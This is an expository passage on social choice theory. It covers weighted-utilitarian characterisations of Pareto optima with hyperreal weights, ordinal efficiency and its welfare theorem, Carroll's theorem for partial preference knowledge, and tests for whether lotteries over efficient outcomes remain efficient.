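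We can also combine the rounds into a single maximisation with infinitesimal weights. The hyperreal numbers extend the ordinary numbers with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. Taking one such infinitesimal ε, we multiply the second round's weights by ε, the third round's by ε², and so on, then add each person's weights across all rounds. For (1, 0), this gives a weight of 1 + ε for person 1 and ε for person 2. The weighted sum is 1 + ε at (1, 0) and 1 at (1, −1). Any other point on the arc gives person 1 less by some ordinary amount, and an infinitesimal weight on person 2's utility cannot make up for that.

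*“Near” Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* calls weights simple if they come from a sequence of rounds in this way. Weights of 1 and 1 + ε are not simple, because the first round would already cover both people, leaving nobody to add. Barbanel and Taylor (2005), in *Characterizing Pareto Optimality Using Hyperreal Numbers*, had earlier used hyperreal numbers to describe efficient divisions of a cake, replacing a more complicated iterative procedure.

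### The proof through faces

The harder half of the theorem is that every efficient point has a suitable sequence of weights. The proof uses the faces of a convex set. A face is a convex subset such that, if it contains a mixture of two points of the set, it also contains both points. The faces of a triangle are its corners, its edges and the whole triangle. A face is exposed if its points are exactly the maximisers of some weighted sum, where the weights may be negative.

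Every face of a triangle other than the triangle itself is exposed. In the extended quarter disc, the point (1, 0) is a face because it is not a mixture of other points in the set. But it is not exposed, because the only line that touches the set there without cutting into it also contains the vertical edge below. That line exposes the whole edge, and (1, 0) is an exposed face of the edge.

The proof generalises this two-step route:

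1. Extend the set downwards by adding every vector that is worse than an attainable one. This leaves the efficient points unchanged. Find the smallest face that contains the efficient point. All its points are efficient. If it contained an inefficient one, we could write the original point as a mixture of that one and another point of the face, and replacing the inefficient one by something better would improve on the original point.
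2. By a known theorem of convex geometry, a chain of faces leads from the whole set to this face, and each is an exposed face of the one before. The dimension falls at every step, so there are at most n steps.
3. Each step has its weights, but some may be negative. A person who has had zero weight so far cannot get a negative weight, because the current face still extends downwards without limit in that person's utility. Someone with positive weight in an earlier round can. In that case, add a large multiple of the previous round's weights. All the remaining points tie under those weights, so the addition changes nothing except to make the negative weights positive. In the quarter disc, second-round weights of −1 and 1 would turn into 1 and 1 after we add twice the first round's 1 and 0.
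4. If someone had zero weight in every round, the final face would extend downwards in that person's utility and so contain inefficient points. By the first step it contains none, so everyone has positive weight by the last round.

### When positive weights suffice

One round is enough if the first exposed face in the chain already consists of efficient points. Che, Kim and colleagues (2024) give an exact condition in their supplement. The efficient points of a closed convex set are exactly the positive-weight maximisers if and only if every efficient point belongs to an exposed face of the downward-extended set that contains only efficient points. In the quarter disc, (1, 0) fails this condition because the face {(1, 0)} is not exposed, and the vertical edge is exposed but contains inefficient points.

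Every polyhedral set, including any set produced by lotteries over finitely many outcomes, meets the condition because all its faces other than the whole set are exposed. The theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell gives another proof, since it implies that every efficient point is a positive-weight maximiser or a limit of such maximisers. The positive-weight maximisers of a polyhedron make up finitely many closed faces, so they include their limits, and every efficient point is therefore one of them. The tilted cone also meets the condition, although it is not a polyhedron. Each of its efficient points maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, even though a sequence of these points converges to an inefficient one.

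Positive weights can also reach every efficient outcome when the options form a polyhedron and each person's utility is the smallest of finitely many linear functions. Such functions can approximate any concave utility function as closely as we like, so a tiny change to the model can be enough to make positive weights suffice. But the weights may then have to be extremely unequal. If we replace the arc of the quarter disc with 1,000 straight edges of equal length whose corners lie on the arc, (1, 0) maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, but only if person 2's weight is at most about 1/1,273 of person 1's.

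Several recent papers rely on the polyhedral case. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) studies how to maximise a further objective, such as the organiser's own, among the efficient solutions. At least one best solution is always a corner of the feasible set. Any best solution is a mixture of corners, and because it is efficient, it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights. Every corner in the mixture must maximise the same sum, so each is also efficient. None of these corners can beat the best solution on the further objective, so they all match its value. If some weights could be zero, the corners might be inefficient and the argument would fail.

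In *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025), groups share divisible goods. A division is efficient exactly when there are positive weights for the members such that each good goes only to groups with the highest weighted sum of members' values for it. Efficiency can therefore be checked one good at a time. *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applies the same result to elected committees by allowing fractional seats. When a voter's utility for a committee is the sum of their utilities for its members, a committee that is efficient among ordinary committees may share no member with any committee that stays efficient once fractional committees are allowed. Outcome D in the running example has the same problem.

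In some cases, weights that may be zero describe the efficient points exactly, without further rounds. One is a closed set whose boundary contains no straight segments, such as a full disc. On the disc, (1, 0) is the only point that maximises person 1's utility, so it is efficient even though person 2 has zero weight. Another is an economy in which people divide goods, everyone's utility is concave, and everyone always wants more of every good. Che and colleagues prove that a person with zero weight must then end up with nothing, because otherwise the group could raise the sum by giving that person's goods to someone with positive weight. This argument does not apply to their example with two goods, because person 1 has no use for the second good.

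### Whether infinitely unequal weights are still utilitarian

*“Near” Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* describes maximising in rounds as close to utilitarianism and supports this with axioms. The axioms apply to a complete ranking of all utility vectors, which a single efficient choice does not provide.

- **Pareto.** If u is at least as good as v for everyone and better for someone, u ranks above v.
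- **Invariance.** The ranking of two vectors stays the same if we multiply all utilities in both by the same positive number, or add a constant to each person's utility in both. The constants may differ between people.
- **Continuity.** If u ranks above v, it still does after any sufficiently small change to u.
- **Weak continuity.** If u ranks above v, there is at least one person whose utility in u we can change slightly, in either direction, without reversing the ranking.

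The paper combines an earlier theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers with two new ones:

| Axioms | Rankings that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Pareto, invariance, continuity | Weighted sums with positive ordinary weights |
| Pareto, invariance, weak continuity | Weighted sums in rounds or, equivalently, with simple infinitesimal weights |
| Pareto, invariance | Weighted sums with any positive hyperreal weights |

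With weights of 1 + ε and ε, (1, 0) ranks above (1, −1). Continuity fails because a tiny cut in person 1's utility in (1, 0) reverses the ranking. Weak continuity holds because person 2's utility can fall from 0 to −0.5 without changing it. Weights of 1 and 1 + ε violate even weak continuity, since (0, 1) ranks above (1, 0) by an infinitesimal margin and a small cut in either person's utility in (0, 1) reverses the ranking.

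The weights also stay the same whatever the utilities are. This distinguishes the approach from rules that favour whoever is worst off, where a person's influence depends on their position. It also distinguishes it from another way of describing efficient points, which needs neither rounds nor infinitesimals. We can take the weighted sums from all the rounds, measure each from the chosen point, and let the welfare of an option be the lowest of the results. For (1, 0), this gives

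W(u) = min{u₁ − 1, (u₁ − 1) + u₂}.

The chosen point, (1, 0), scores 0. The point (1, −1) scores −1, and every other point on the arc scores below 0 because it gives person 1 less than 1. But this welfare function is not a weighted sum, because its weights depend on which expression is lower. The constants also matter, since (1, −1) would score 0 and tie with (1, 0) if the second expression were u₁ + u₂. To rule out such ties, Che and colleagues require that the weights from the last round, which cover everyone, determine the score of every maximiser. They know of no natural axioms for these functions and consider them further from utilitarianism.

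These arguments show that the rounds keep most of the mathematical form of a weighted sum, but they are less convincing about its utilitarian content. A utilitarian weighs one person's loss against another's gain, and with ordinary weights a large enough gain always outweighs a given loss. With weights of 1 + ε and ε, no gain to person 2, however large, outweighs even the smallest ordinary loss to person 1, so person 2's utility only breaks ties. Rescaling the utilities does not help, because an infinitesimal weight multiplied by any ordinary number is still infinitesimal.

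Such a ranking also conflicts with expected utility theory for the group. It puts (1, 0) above (1, −1) and (1, −1) above (0, 0). The continuity axiom then requires some lottery between (1, 0) and (0, 0), with the chance of (1, 0) high enough but below one, to rank above (1, −1). But every such lottery gives person 1 an expected utility below 1, so it ranks below (1, −1).

Ordinary weights can be very unequal too, and economists still call them "utilitarian". *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes competitive markets as maximising a weighted sum whose weights follow "one dollar one vote". It contrasts these with Francis Edgeworth's idea of basing weights on the smallest change in utility that each person can notice. The smaller this change is on a person's utility scale, the larger that person's weight. The paper likens this weighting to "one person one vote". If everyone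 can notice some finite change, and nobody can notice arbitrarily small ones, all of these weights are positive ordinary numbers. Someone who accepts this way of comparing people would then never choose (1, 0) in the quarter disc.

A group that uses only positive weights can still get as close as it likes to any efficient point, by the theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell. With weights of 1 and 0.01, it chooses about (0.99995, 0.01) instead of (1, 0), so person 1 loses only about 0.00005 in utility.

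## Finding utilities when only rankings are known

Groups often don't know everyone's utilities. Voters rank candidates and families rank schools, but they don't usually say how they compare lotteries. Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2026), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, give two reasons why a planner might work with rankings alone. People may find it hard to state their preferences over all lotteries, and a procedure that uses more than rankings may give them a reason to misreport.

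Without utilities, we cannot draw the utility possibility set or look for weights, but we can still use rankings to show that some lotteries are inefficient. For each remaining lottery, there are utilities that agree with the rankings and give it the highest expected total utility.

### Comparing lotteries by rankings

For a lottery p, a person i and an outcome x, let Pᵢ(p, x) be the probability that p gives person i something at least as good as x. The lottery p stochastically dominates another lottery q for person i if

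Pᵢ(p, x) ≥ Pᵢ(q, x) for every outcome x.

If at least one of these inequalities is strict, p is better than q for that person by stochastic dominance.

Person 1 in the running example ranks the outcomes A, C, D, B. A coin toss between A and D gives this person a 50 per cent chance of A, a 50 per cent chance of something at least as good as C, and a 100 per cent chance of something at least as good as D. For a coin toss between C and B, the three chances are 0, 50 and 50 per cent, so the toss between A and D dominates it. Neither C for certain nor a coin toss between A and B dominates the other, because the toss gives a higher chance of A but a lower chance of something at least as good as C.

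Stochastic dominance captures everything that a ranking implies about expected utility. To see why, we can write person 1's expected utility as the utility of the worst outcome plus a series of steps:

U(p) = u(B) + [u(D) − u(B)] P₁(p, D) + [u(C) − u(D)] P₁(p, C) + [u(A) − u(C)] P₁(p, A).

The ranking makes every bracket positive but doesn't determine its size. If p gives at least as high a probability as q at every step, then p has at least as high an expected utility, whatever the sizes of the brackets. If p gives a lower probability at some step, then q has the higher expected utility when that step's bracket is large enough relative to the others. So p dominates q exactly when every utility function that agrees with the ranking gives p at least as high an expected utility as q.

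A lottery is ordinally efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for everyone by stochastic dominance and better for someone. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, introduced this standard and placed it between efficiency for people's actual utilities and ex-post efficiency, which allows only efficient outcomes to have positive probability. A lottery that is efficient for people's actual utilities is ordinally efficient, because a dominating lottery would raise someone's expected utility without lowering anyone's. An ordinally efficient lottery is ex-post efficient, because if it gave some probability to an inefficient outcome, moving that probability to a Pareto improvement would produce a dominating lottery.

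### The theorem and a six-outcome example

A lottery is ordinally efficient exactly when each person can be assigned a utility function that agrees with their ranking, such that every outcome with positive probability has the highest total utility available. This result is called the ordinal efficiency welfare theorem.

Echenique and colleagues give an example with three people and six outcomes:

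- Person 1 ranks them a, x, b, y, c, z.
- Person 2 ranks them b, z, c, x, a, y.
- Person 3 ranks them c, y, a, z, b, x.

For any two outcomes, at least one person prefers each to the other, so all six are efficient. Suppose that each person's utilities are 5 for their first choice, 4 for their second, and so on down to 0:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
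| a | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| b | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| x | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| y | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| z | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The lottery that gives a, b and c a third each therefore has a utilitarian representation, and by the theorem it is ordinally efficient.

No utilities that agree with the rankings represent the even lottery on x, y and z. Person 1 prefers a to x, b to y, and c to z. Person 2 prefers b to z, c to x, and a to y. Person 3 prefers c to y, a to z, and b to x. So for each person, the utilities of a, b and c add up to more than those of x, y and z. Adding across people gives

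W(a) + W(b) + W(c) > W(x) + W(y) + W(z),

where W is the total utility of an outcome. If x, y and z all had the highest total M, the right-hand side would be 3M, and at least one of a, b and c would have a total above M, which is impossible.

The even lottery on a, b and c also stochastically dominates the even lottery on x, y and z for everyone. It gives each person an equal chance of their first, third and fifth choices, while the other gives an equal chance of their second, fourth and sixth. A planner can therefore recommend switching to the lottery on a, b and c without knowing anyone's utilities.

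### From a conjecture to a proof

Bogomolnaia and Moulin studied a narrower problem, in which a lottery gives each person one indivisible object. They conjectured that every ordinally efficient lottery maximises total expected utility for some utilities that agree with the rankings. McLennan (2002) proved the conjecture in *Ordinal efficiency and the polyhedral separating hyperplane theorem*, using a new separation theorem for sets with flat sides.

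Manea (2008), in *A constructive proof of the ordinal efficiency welfare theorem*, replaced the geometry with a short construction based on a relation between objects. If nobody is indifferent between any two objects, the relation links a to b whenever someone prefers a to b but has a positive chance of getting b. If these links formed a cycle, the people involved could all gain by trading small chances around it. An ordinally efficient lottery therefore has no such cycle, so we can order the objects consistently with all the links. Manea builds the utilities from such an order.

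In 2010, Carroll extended the theorem from objects to any finite set of outcomes, with ties allowed, and to planners who know either more or less than people's rankings. *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions* (Aziz, Brandl and Brandt, 2015) extended it further to some preferences that violate expected utility.

A proof by linear programming also shows how to compute the utilities. It adapts the slack test for known utilities by setting a target for each person and each outcome, namely the probability of getting something at least as good. For a lottery q under test, the programme is:

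maximise the sum of all the slacks sᵢ(x)

subject to Pᵢ(p, x) = Pᵢ(q, x) + sᵢ(x) for every person i and outcome x,

where p must be a lottery and no slack may be negative. The lottery q is ordinally efficient exactly when the maximum is zero.

The dual programme has a variable λᵢ(x) ≥ 1 for each of these constraints. We define person i's utility uᵢ(y) as the sum of λᵢ(x) over all outcomes x that are no better than y for person i. A better outcome then has a utility at least 1 higher, and tied outcomes have equal utilities, so the utilities agree with the ranking. Person i's expected utility from p is the sum of λᵢ(x)Pᵢ(p, x) over all outcomes x.

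With these utilities, the dual minimises the gap between the highest total utility of any outcome and the expected total of q. By the duality theorem, the smallest gap equals the largest total slack. So if q is ordinally efficient, some utilities make the gap zero, and under them every outcome in q's support has the highest total utility.

For the even lottery on x, y and z, setting every λᵢ(x) to 1 gives utilities from 6 down to 1. The totals are 12 for a, b and c, and 9 for x, y and z, so the gap is 3. For each of the three people, switching to the even lottery on a, b and c adds one third to the probability of getting something at least as good as a, and does the same for b and for c, so the total slack is also 3. Because the gap and the slack are equal, neither programme has a better solution.

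*Ordinal efficiency under the lens of duality theory* (Athanassoglou, 2010) applies this method to assigning objects. It defines the ordinal efficiency deficit as the negative of the largest total slack. If three people rank the objects abc, bca and cab, and each gets every object with probability one third, the deficit is −3. Giving everyone their favourite would raise each person's chance of their first choice by two thirds and their chance of one of their top two by one third.

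Echenique and colleagues prove the theorem for general outcomes in a similar way. They write the conditions on the utilities as a system of linear equations and inequalities. If the system has no solution, Farkas's lemma gives multipliers that combine these conditions into a contradiction. They use these multipliers to construct a small shift in the lottery's probabilities that helps someone and harms nobody.

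### Every efficient sure outcome passes

A sure outcome is ordinally efficient whenever it is efficient among sure outcomes. Let e be such an outcome, and suppose some lottery is at least as good as e for everyone by stochastic dominance. Because e is certain, every outcome in the lottery's support must be at least as good as e for everyone. Since e is efficient, none of these outcomes can be better for anyone, so the lottery is not an improvement.

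We can also write down the utilities directly:

1. Give e a utility of 0 for everyone.
2. Give the outcomes that a person likes better than e small positive utilities in the right order. Make them so small that the largest ones for all the people add up to less than 1.
3. Give the outcomes that a person likes less than e utilities of −1 or lower, also in the right order.

Any outcome that someone likes less than e has a negative total, because the others' gains cannot make up for that person's loss of at least 1. If nobody likes an outcome less than e, then nobody likes it more either, since e is efficient, so the outcome's total is 0. So no outcome has a higher total than e.

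We have already seen utilities that give D the highest total in the running example. This method gives others, such as:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −2 | −1.8 |
| B | −1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method assumes that people gain almost nothing from outcomes they prefer to D and lose a lot from outcomes they like less than D. We could make the same assumption about A, B or C instead. So when outcomes are certain, the existence of suitable utilities shows only that the outcome is efficient.

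The theorem is more demanding for lotteries, because a single set of utilities must give every outcome in the support the highest total. In the six-outcome example, the method finds one set of utilities for x, another for y and a third for z, but no single set gives all three outcomes the highest total.

### Carroll's theorem for partial knowledge

A planner may not even know full rankings. Carroll mentions school districts that ask families only for their top few choices. Or the planner may know more than rankings, for instance because people have chosen between some lotteries, or because it is reasonable to assume that a second copy of a good adds less utility than the first.

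To cover such cases, Carroll gives each person i a set Uᵢ of possible utility functions on a finite set of outcomes. One lottery dominates another if, for every choice of possible utility functions, it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Each set must be non-empty and meet two conditions:

- **Convexity.** If two utility functions are possible, so is every weighted average of them.
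- **Relative openness.** If two utility functions are possible, we can extend the straight line through them slightly beyond either one without leaving the set.

The set of utility functions that agree with a ranking meets both conditions. The average of two such functions gives the same ranking. Extending the line through them slightly past either one does not reverse any strict preference, and ties hold along the whole line.

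Carroll's theorem is that if no lottery dominates L, then there are possible utility functions uᵢ and positive weights wᵢ such that L maximises

w₁u₁(p) + w₂u₂(p) + … + wₙuₙ(p)

over all lotteries p, where uᵢ(p) is the expected utility of p. The weights are unnecessary when only rankings are known, but here the planner may know the scale of someone's utilities.

The converse holds, as it does for known utilities, because a lottery that dominated L would always have a higher weighted sum.

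For the harder direction, we use the term "candidate sum" for any weighted sum of possible utility functions with positive weights. In simplified form, the proof has four steps:

1. For every rival lottery, some candidate sum does not rank the rival above L. Since the rival does not dominate L, there are possible utilities for which either someone strictly prefers L or everyone is indifferent. If someone strictly prefers L, we give that person a very large weight. If everyone is indifferent, we simply add the utilities.
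2. The candidate sum in step 1 may depend on the rival, but the theorem needs one that works against all rivals. Suppose there is none. Then the candidate sums and the functions that L maximises are two convex sets with nothing in common, so a plane separates them. The plane gives a list d of changes in the outcomes' probabilities. These changes have a value of at least zero under every candidate sum and at most zero under every function that L maximises. Because there are finitely many outcomes, we can also choose d so that its value is positive under at least one candidate sum.
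3. Adding a small multiple of d to L gives another lottery. The changes add up to zero, because L maximises every constant function, positive or negative. They also do not lower the probability of any outcome z outside L's support. L maximises the function that is −1 at z and 0 elsewhere, and lowering z's probability would have a positive value under it.
4. Every candidate sum ranks this new lottery at least as high as L. By step 1, some candidate sum s ranks the two equally, and by the choice of d, some candidate sum t ranks the new lottery higher. We now extend the line from t through s slightly beyond s. By openness, this gives another candidate sum, and it ranks the new lottery below L, which is a contradiction.

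Carroll also applies the theorem to people with incomplete preferences over lotteries, who cannot compare some lotteries. Suppose these preferences satisfy independence and continuity, and no lottery dominates L. Then we can complete the preferences in a way that keeps every strict preference and makes L efficient.

### What happens without the conditions

Carroll shows with three examples, each with one person, that the theorem can fail if we drop any of its conditions.

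**Without convexity.** The planner knows only that the person is not indifferent between the two possible outcomes, a and b. No lottery dominates a fair coin toss between them, because any other lottery makes one outcome less likely, and the person may prefer that outcome. But the toss is never the best lottery, because the person would rather have their preferred outcome for certain.

**Without openness.** There are three outcomes, a, b and c, and the planner knows that the person either prefers b to a, or is indifferent between a and b and prefers c to both. No lottery is certain to be better than a. A lottery that gives c a positive probability may be worse, because the person may prefer b to a and find c terrible. A lottery that mixes only a and b may be no better, because the person may be indifferent between them. But a is never the best choice, because the person prefers b to a in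 the first case and c to a in the second.

Suppose there are infinitely many outcomes, the numbers x from 0 to 1, and a person's utility is rx − tx², where r and t are positive but unknown. No lottery dominates getting 0 for certain, because any other lottery has a positive average x², so its expected utility is negative if t is large enough compared with r. But 0 is never optimal, because for any given r and t, every positive x below r/t is better.

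Openness is unnecessary if we make the stronger assumption that, for every rival to L, someone may strictly prefer L. In the example without openness, the lottery that gives a for certain does not meet this condition, because nobody can strictly prefer it to a mixture of a and b.

For planners who know only rankings over a finite list of outcomes, all the conditions hold. With other kinds of knowledge, convexity is the condition most likely to fail in practice, because it excludes "either/or" knowledge. For example, a planner might know that a family's first choice is either the school near its home or the school near a parent's workplace, but not which. Averaging a utility function of each type can produce one that ranks a third school first.

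### Rankings for some people, utilities for others

*Efficiency under a Combination of Ordinal and Cardinal Information on Preferences* (Athanassoglou, 2011) studies how to assign objects when the planner has rankings for some people and several benchmark utility functions for each of the others. Each person in the second group has a true utility function that is a weighted sum of their benchmarks, with positive weights that the planner does not know.

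In one example, persons 1 and 2 have rankings of three objects, while person 3 has three benchmarks, one for each of three possible states of the world:

| Benchmark | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 50 | 90 |
| Third | 43 | 45 | 44 |

The benchmarks rank the objects differently, so person 3 has no definite ranking. Some lotteries can still be compared, because a lottery that scores higher on all three benchmarks is better for person 3 whatever the weights are. For example, a lottery that gives a with probability 20 per cent and c otherwise scores 20.8 on the first benchmark and 72.2 on the second, while getting b for certain scores 5 and 50. If these were the only benchmarks, the lottery would be better whatever the weights are. But on the third benchmark the lottery scores 43.8 and b scores 45, so the comparison is unresolved.

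Athanassoglou proves by linear programming that every undominated assignment maximises total expected utility for some utilities that fit all the information. The proof also shows that a finite list of utility profiles, each with one utility function per person, is enough to do this for all undominated assignments. The constraints of the dual programme are the same for every assignment, and some best solution is always at one of the finitely many corners of the set they define. Each corner gives one profile on the list.

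### Efficiency for some utilities or for the actual ones

The main criticism of ordinal efficiency is that a lottery need only be efficient for some utilities that agree with the rankings, and these may not be anyone's actual utilities. Heo and colleagues therefore call it "ambiguous efficiency". They propose a stricter standard, "unambiguous efficiency", which requires the lottery to be efficient for all utilities that agree with the rankings. They trace the idea to Allan Gibbard, who applied it in 1977 to voting rules that involve chance.

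The two standards can be very far apart, as the running example shows:

| Requirement | Lotteries over A, B, C and D that meet it |
|---|---|
| Efficient for some utilities that agree with the rankings | All |
| Efficient for the actual utilities | Those with only B and C, or only C and A, in their support |
| Efficient for all utilities that agree with the rankings | Only A for certain and B for certain |

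Every lottery meets the weakest requirement because the two people have opposite rankings. If person 1's utilities for A, C, D and B are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and person 2's are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the two utilities add up to 3 for every outcome.

Choosing A or B for certain meets the strictest requirement because each is one person's only favourite, so any change harms that person. No other lottery meets it. If a lottery gives C or D a positive probability, both people may regard C and D as barely better than their worst outcome, and moving that probability to A and B in equal parts would then help both. If a lottery mixes only A and B, both people may regard C as almost as good as their favourite, and both would then prefer C for certain.

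Heo and colleagues give an example in which an ordinally efficient lottery leaves large gains unused. Three people share three objects by lottery, and all of them rank a above b above c. Everyone's utility is 1 for a and 0 for c. The utility of b is close to 1 for person 1 and close to 0 for the others. If we set it at 0.9 and 0.1, a change in the lottery has these effects:

| | Chances of a, b, c before | Expected utility before | Chances of a, b, c after | Expected utility after |
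|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | ½, 0, ½ | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.9 |
| Persons 2 and 3, each | ¼, ½, ¼ | 0.3 | ½, 0, ½ | 0.5 |

Everyone gains, but the original lottery is still ordinally efficient. A lottery that dominated it would have to give each person at least the same chance of a. These chances always add up to 1, so nobody's chance could be higher. The same argument applies to the chance of getting a or b, so no other division of the chances dominates the original.

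This argument holds whatever the original chances were. When everyone has the same ranking, every way of dividing the objects by lottery is ordinally efficient. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for everyone satisfy the theorem, because every assignment then has a total utility of 3. The original lottery and the better one both have this total, so these utilities give no reason to choose one over the other.

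The stricter standard avoids this problem but rules out many lotteries that seem reasonable. Heo and colleagues prove that, in an unambiguously efficient assignment, no two people can both have a positive chance of getting each of the same three objects. Three people with the same ranking therefore cannot each have a one-third chance of getting every object.

Heo and colleagues accept this conflict with equal treatment. They argue that when the planner sees only rankings, equal treatment can leave people worse off than they need to be. Suppose that 100 people rank 100 objects in the same order, and each person gets each object with probability 1 per cent. Person 1 values the top two objects almost equally and the rest at almost nothing, while everyone else values only the top object highly. Person 1's expected utility is then about 0.02, on a scale from 0 for the worst object to 1 for the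 best. But person 1 could trade chances of the low-valued objects, plus a tiny part of the chance of the top one, for other people's chances of the second object. In the extreme case, this raises person 1's expected utility almost to 1 and harms nobody.

Ordinal efficiency is therefore better suited to rejecting lotteries than to recommending them. If a lottery fails, another lottery is better whatever the actual utilities are, so the planner has a strong reason to switch. Passing shows only that the rankings alone do not prove the lottery inefficient. This supports Carroll's view that the standard is natural for a planner with incomplete knowledge, since no specific alternative is sure to be an improvement. Aziz and colleagues call a lottery that is efficient for some plausible preferences "potentially efficient", a more accurate term than "efficient".

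A planner who can learn more than rankings has a reason to do so. *Efficient Random Assignment with Cardinal and Ordinal Preferences* studies assignment when some people know their utilities and others know only their rankings. Even if everyone reports truthfully, no procedure that ignores the reported utilities is utilitarian efficient.

Extra information makes Carroll's test stricter, because a rival lottery has to be better under fewer possible utility functions. If each person has only one possible utility function, the test is the same as efficiency for known utilities. Much less information is often enough to rule out an option. If the planner in the running example learns only that both people prefer a coin toss between B and C to D, the toss dominates D, so D fails the test.

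## Checking whether a mixture of efficient outcomes is still efficient

When people disagree about which of two efficient outcomes to choose, they can compromise by tossing a coin. The toss is ex-post efficient because both possible outcomes are efficient. But it may be ordinally inefficient, which means that another lottery is better for someone and at least as good for everyone, whatever utilities fit their rankings of the outcomes.

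### A coin toss among five voters

Echenique and colleagues give an example with five voters and four outcomes. Each voter approves of some outcomes and makes no finer distinctions:

| Outcome | Voters who approve |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 3, 4 |
| b | 2, 5 |
| c | 1, 5 |
| d | 2, 3 |

No group of approvers contains another, so any switch takes an approved outcome away from somebody. All four outcomes are therefore efficient.

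Suppose that voters 1 and 5 argue for c, voters 2 and 3 argue for d, and they agree to toss a fair coin. Each of these four voters then has a 50 per cent chance of an approved outcome, and voter 4 has no chance. A coin toss between a and b would give all five voters a 50 per cent chance, so voter 4 would gain and nobody would lose.

Outcomes c and d have four approvals between them, while a and b have five. The problem is hard to see if we look at the outcomes one at a time, because b, c and d have two each.

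A voter who only approves or disapproves of outcomes wants the highest possible chance of an approved one, whatever numbers we use for the utilities. Ordinal efficiency therefore avoids its main weakness here, which is that a lottery may be efficient only for utilities that nobody has.

### Only the support matters

Changing the odds would not make the compromise efficient. If c had a probability of 99 per cent and d had 1 per cent, we could take one percentage point from each and give one each to a and b, which would again help voter 4 and harm nobody.

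By the ordinal efficiency welfare theorem, a lottery is ordinally efficient exactly when some utilities that agree with the rankings give the highest total to every outcome in its support, meaning every outcome with positive probability. So if a lottery is ordinally efficient, every lottery whose support is contained in its support is too.

In the example, let voter i have utility λᵢ > 0 from an approved outcome and 0 from any other. Adding up the approvals gives

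W(a) + W(b) = W(c) + W(d) + λ₄,

where W is the total utility of an outcome. If c and d both had the highest total M, the right-hand side would be more than 2M, so a or b would have a total above M. No utilities can therefore put both c and d at the top. But if λ₅ is 2 and the others are 1, then a, b and c all have a total of 3, and d has 2. If λ₂ is 2 instead, then a, b and d have 3, and c has 2. The ordinally efficient lotteries are thus exactly those that do not give positive probability to both c and d.

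We can picture the lotteries over four outcomes as a tetrahedron, or a simplex for any number of outcomes, with the sure outcomes at its corners. In the example, the ordinally efficient lotteries fill two triangular faces, abc and abd, which meet along the edge ab. Aziz and colleagues show that the ordinally efficient lotteries always form a union of faces, because for any given utilities, the lotteries with the highest total utility fill one face. They also prove that this union is connected, so a continuous path within it joins any two ordinally efficient lotteries. In the example, a path from c to d can go through a. A coin toss between c and d is outside the union, because it lies on the edge cd, and only the endpoints of that edge are ordinally efficient.

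A lottery with a smaller support is also optimal for more utilities, because fewer outcomes have to tie for the highest total. *Characterizing SW-Efficiency in the Social Choice Domain* (Aziz, 2015) examines a stricter standard based on this fact, which rules out a lottery if another is optimal for all the same utilities and at least one more. The coin toss between a and b fails because choosing a for certain is optimal whenever the toss is, and also when a alone has the highest total, as it does if every λᵢ is 1. In general, the standard rules out every lottery whose support contains two outcomes that two people rank in opposite ways. This excludes almost all compromise by lottery, so counting the utilities that favour an option is a poor way to judge it.

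### When every mixture is efficient

A group may want to know whether every mixture of its efficient outcomes is also efficient. Echenique and colleagues prove that every mixture is ordinally efficient exactly when there are utilities that agree with the rankings and have the same sum at every efficient outcome.

If the lottery that gives every efficient outcome the same probability is ordinally efficient, then by the theorem there are utilities under which all efficient outcomes have the same total. Conversely, suppose such utilities exist. Any inefficient outcome has a lower total, because some efficient outcome is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Every mixture of efficient outcomes therefore has the highest total available, so it is ordinally efficient.

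The running example with outcomes A, B, C and D meets this condition because the utilities we saw earlier give all four outcomes a total of 3. The five-voter example fails it because λ₄ is positive.

Checking coin tosses between pairs of outcomes is not enough. Recall the example with three people and six outcomes:

- Person 1 ranks them a, x, b, y, c, z.
- Person 2 ranks them b, z, c, x, a, y.
- Person 3 ranks them c, y, a, z, b, x.

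We have seen that the even lottery on x, y and z is not ordinally efficient, but a coin toss between any two of these outcomes is efficient. Take the toss between x and y. A lottery that dominated it could not give c or z any probability, because person 1 ranks both below y. Person 3 needs at least a 50 per cent chance of c or y, so y must have at least 50 per cent. Person 1 needs at least a 50 per cent chance of a or x, so b has no probability. Person 2 needs at least a 50 per cent chance of x or something better, and the better outcomes, b, z and c, have no probability. So x must have 50 per cent, and the lottery is the original toss. The same argument works for the other two pairs, because the rankings have the same cyclic pattern.

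Echenique and colleagues describe all such failures under strict rankings by comparing them to a vote count. Imagine that each outcome is an envelope containing slips for one of two candidates, Red or Blue, and that the candidates have equally many slips overall. Each person opens the envelopes in order of preference, best first. Some mixture fails exactly when we can fill envelopes for some of the efficient outcomes so that Blue is never ahead in anyone's count. The smallest case has four people and four outcomes, with one slip in each envelope:

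- Person 1 ranks them a, x, b, y.
- Person 2 ranks them b, x, a, y.
- Person 3 ranks them a, y, b, x.
- Person 4 ranks them b, y, a, x.

If a and b are Red and x and y are Blue, then counting down from the top of anyone's ranking, there are always at least as many Red outcomes as Blue. A coin toss between a and b gives everyone their first or third choice, while a toss between x and y gives everyone their second or fourth.

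### The test, step by step

Echenique and colleagues also turn the condition into a test that runs in polynomial time, so it remains practical for large problems. It searches for a shift of probability among the efficient outcomes that helps someone and harms nobody:

1. Find the efficient outcomes by comparing every pair of outcomes for every person. With m outcomes and n people, this takes about m²n comparisons.
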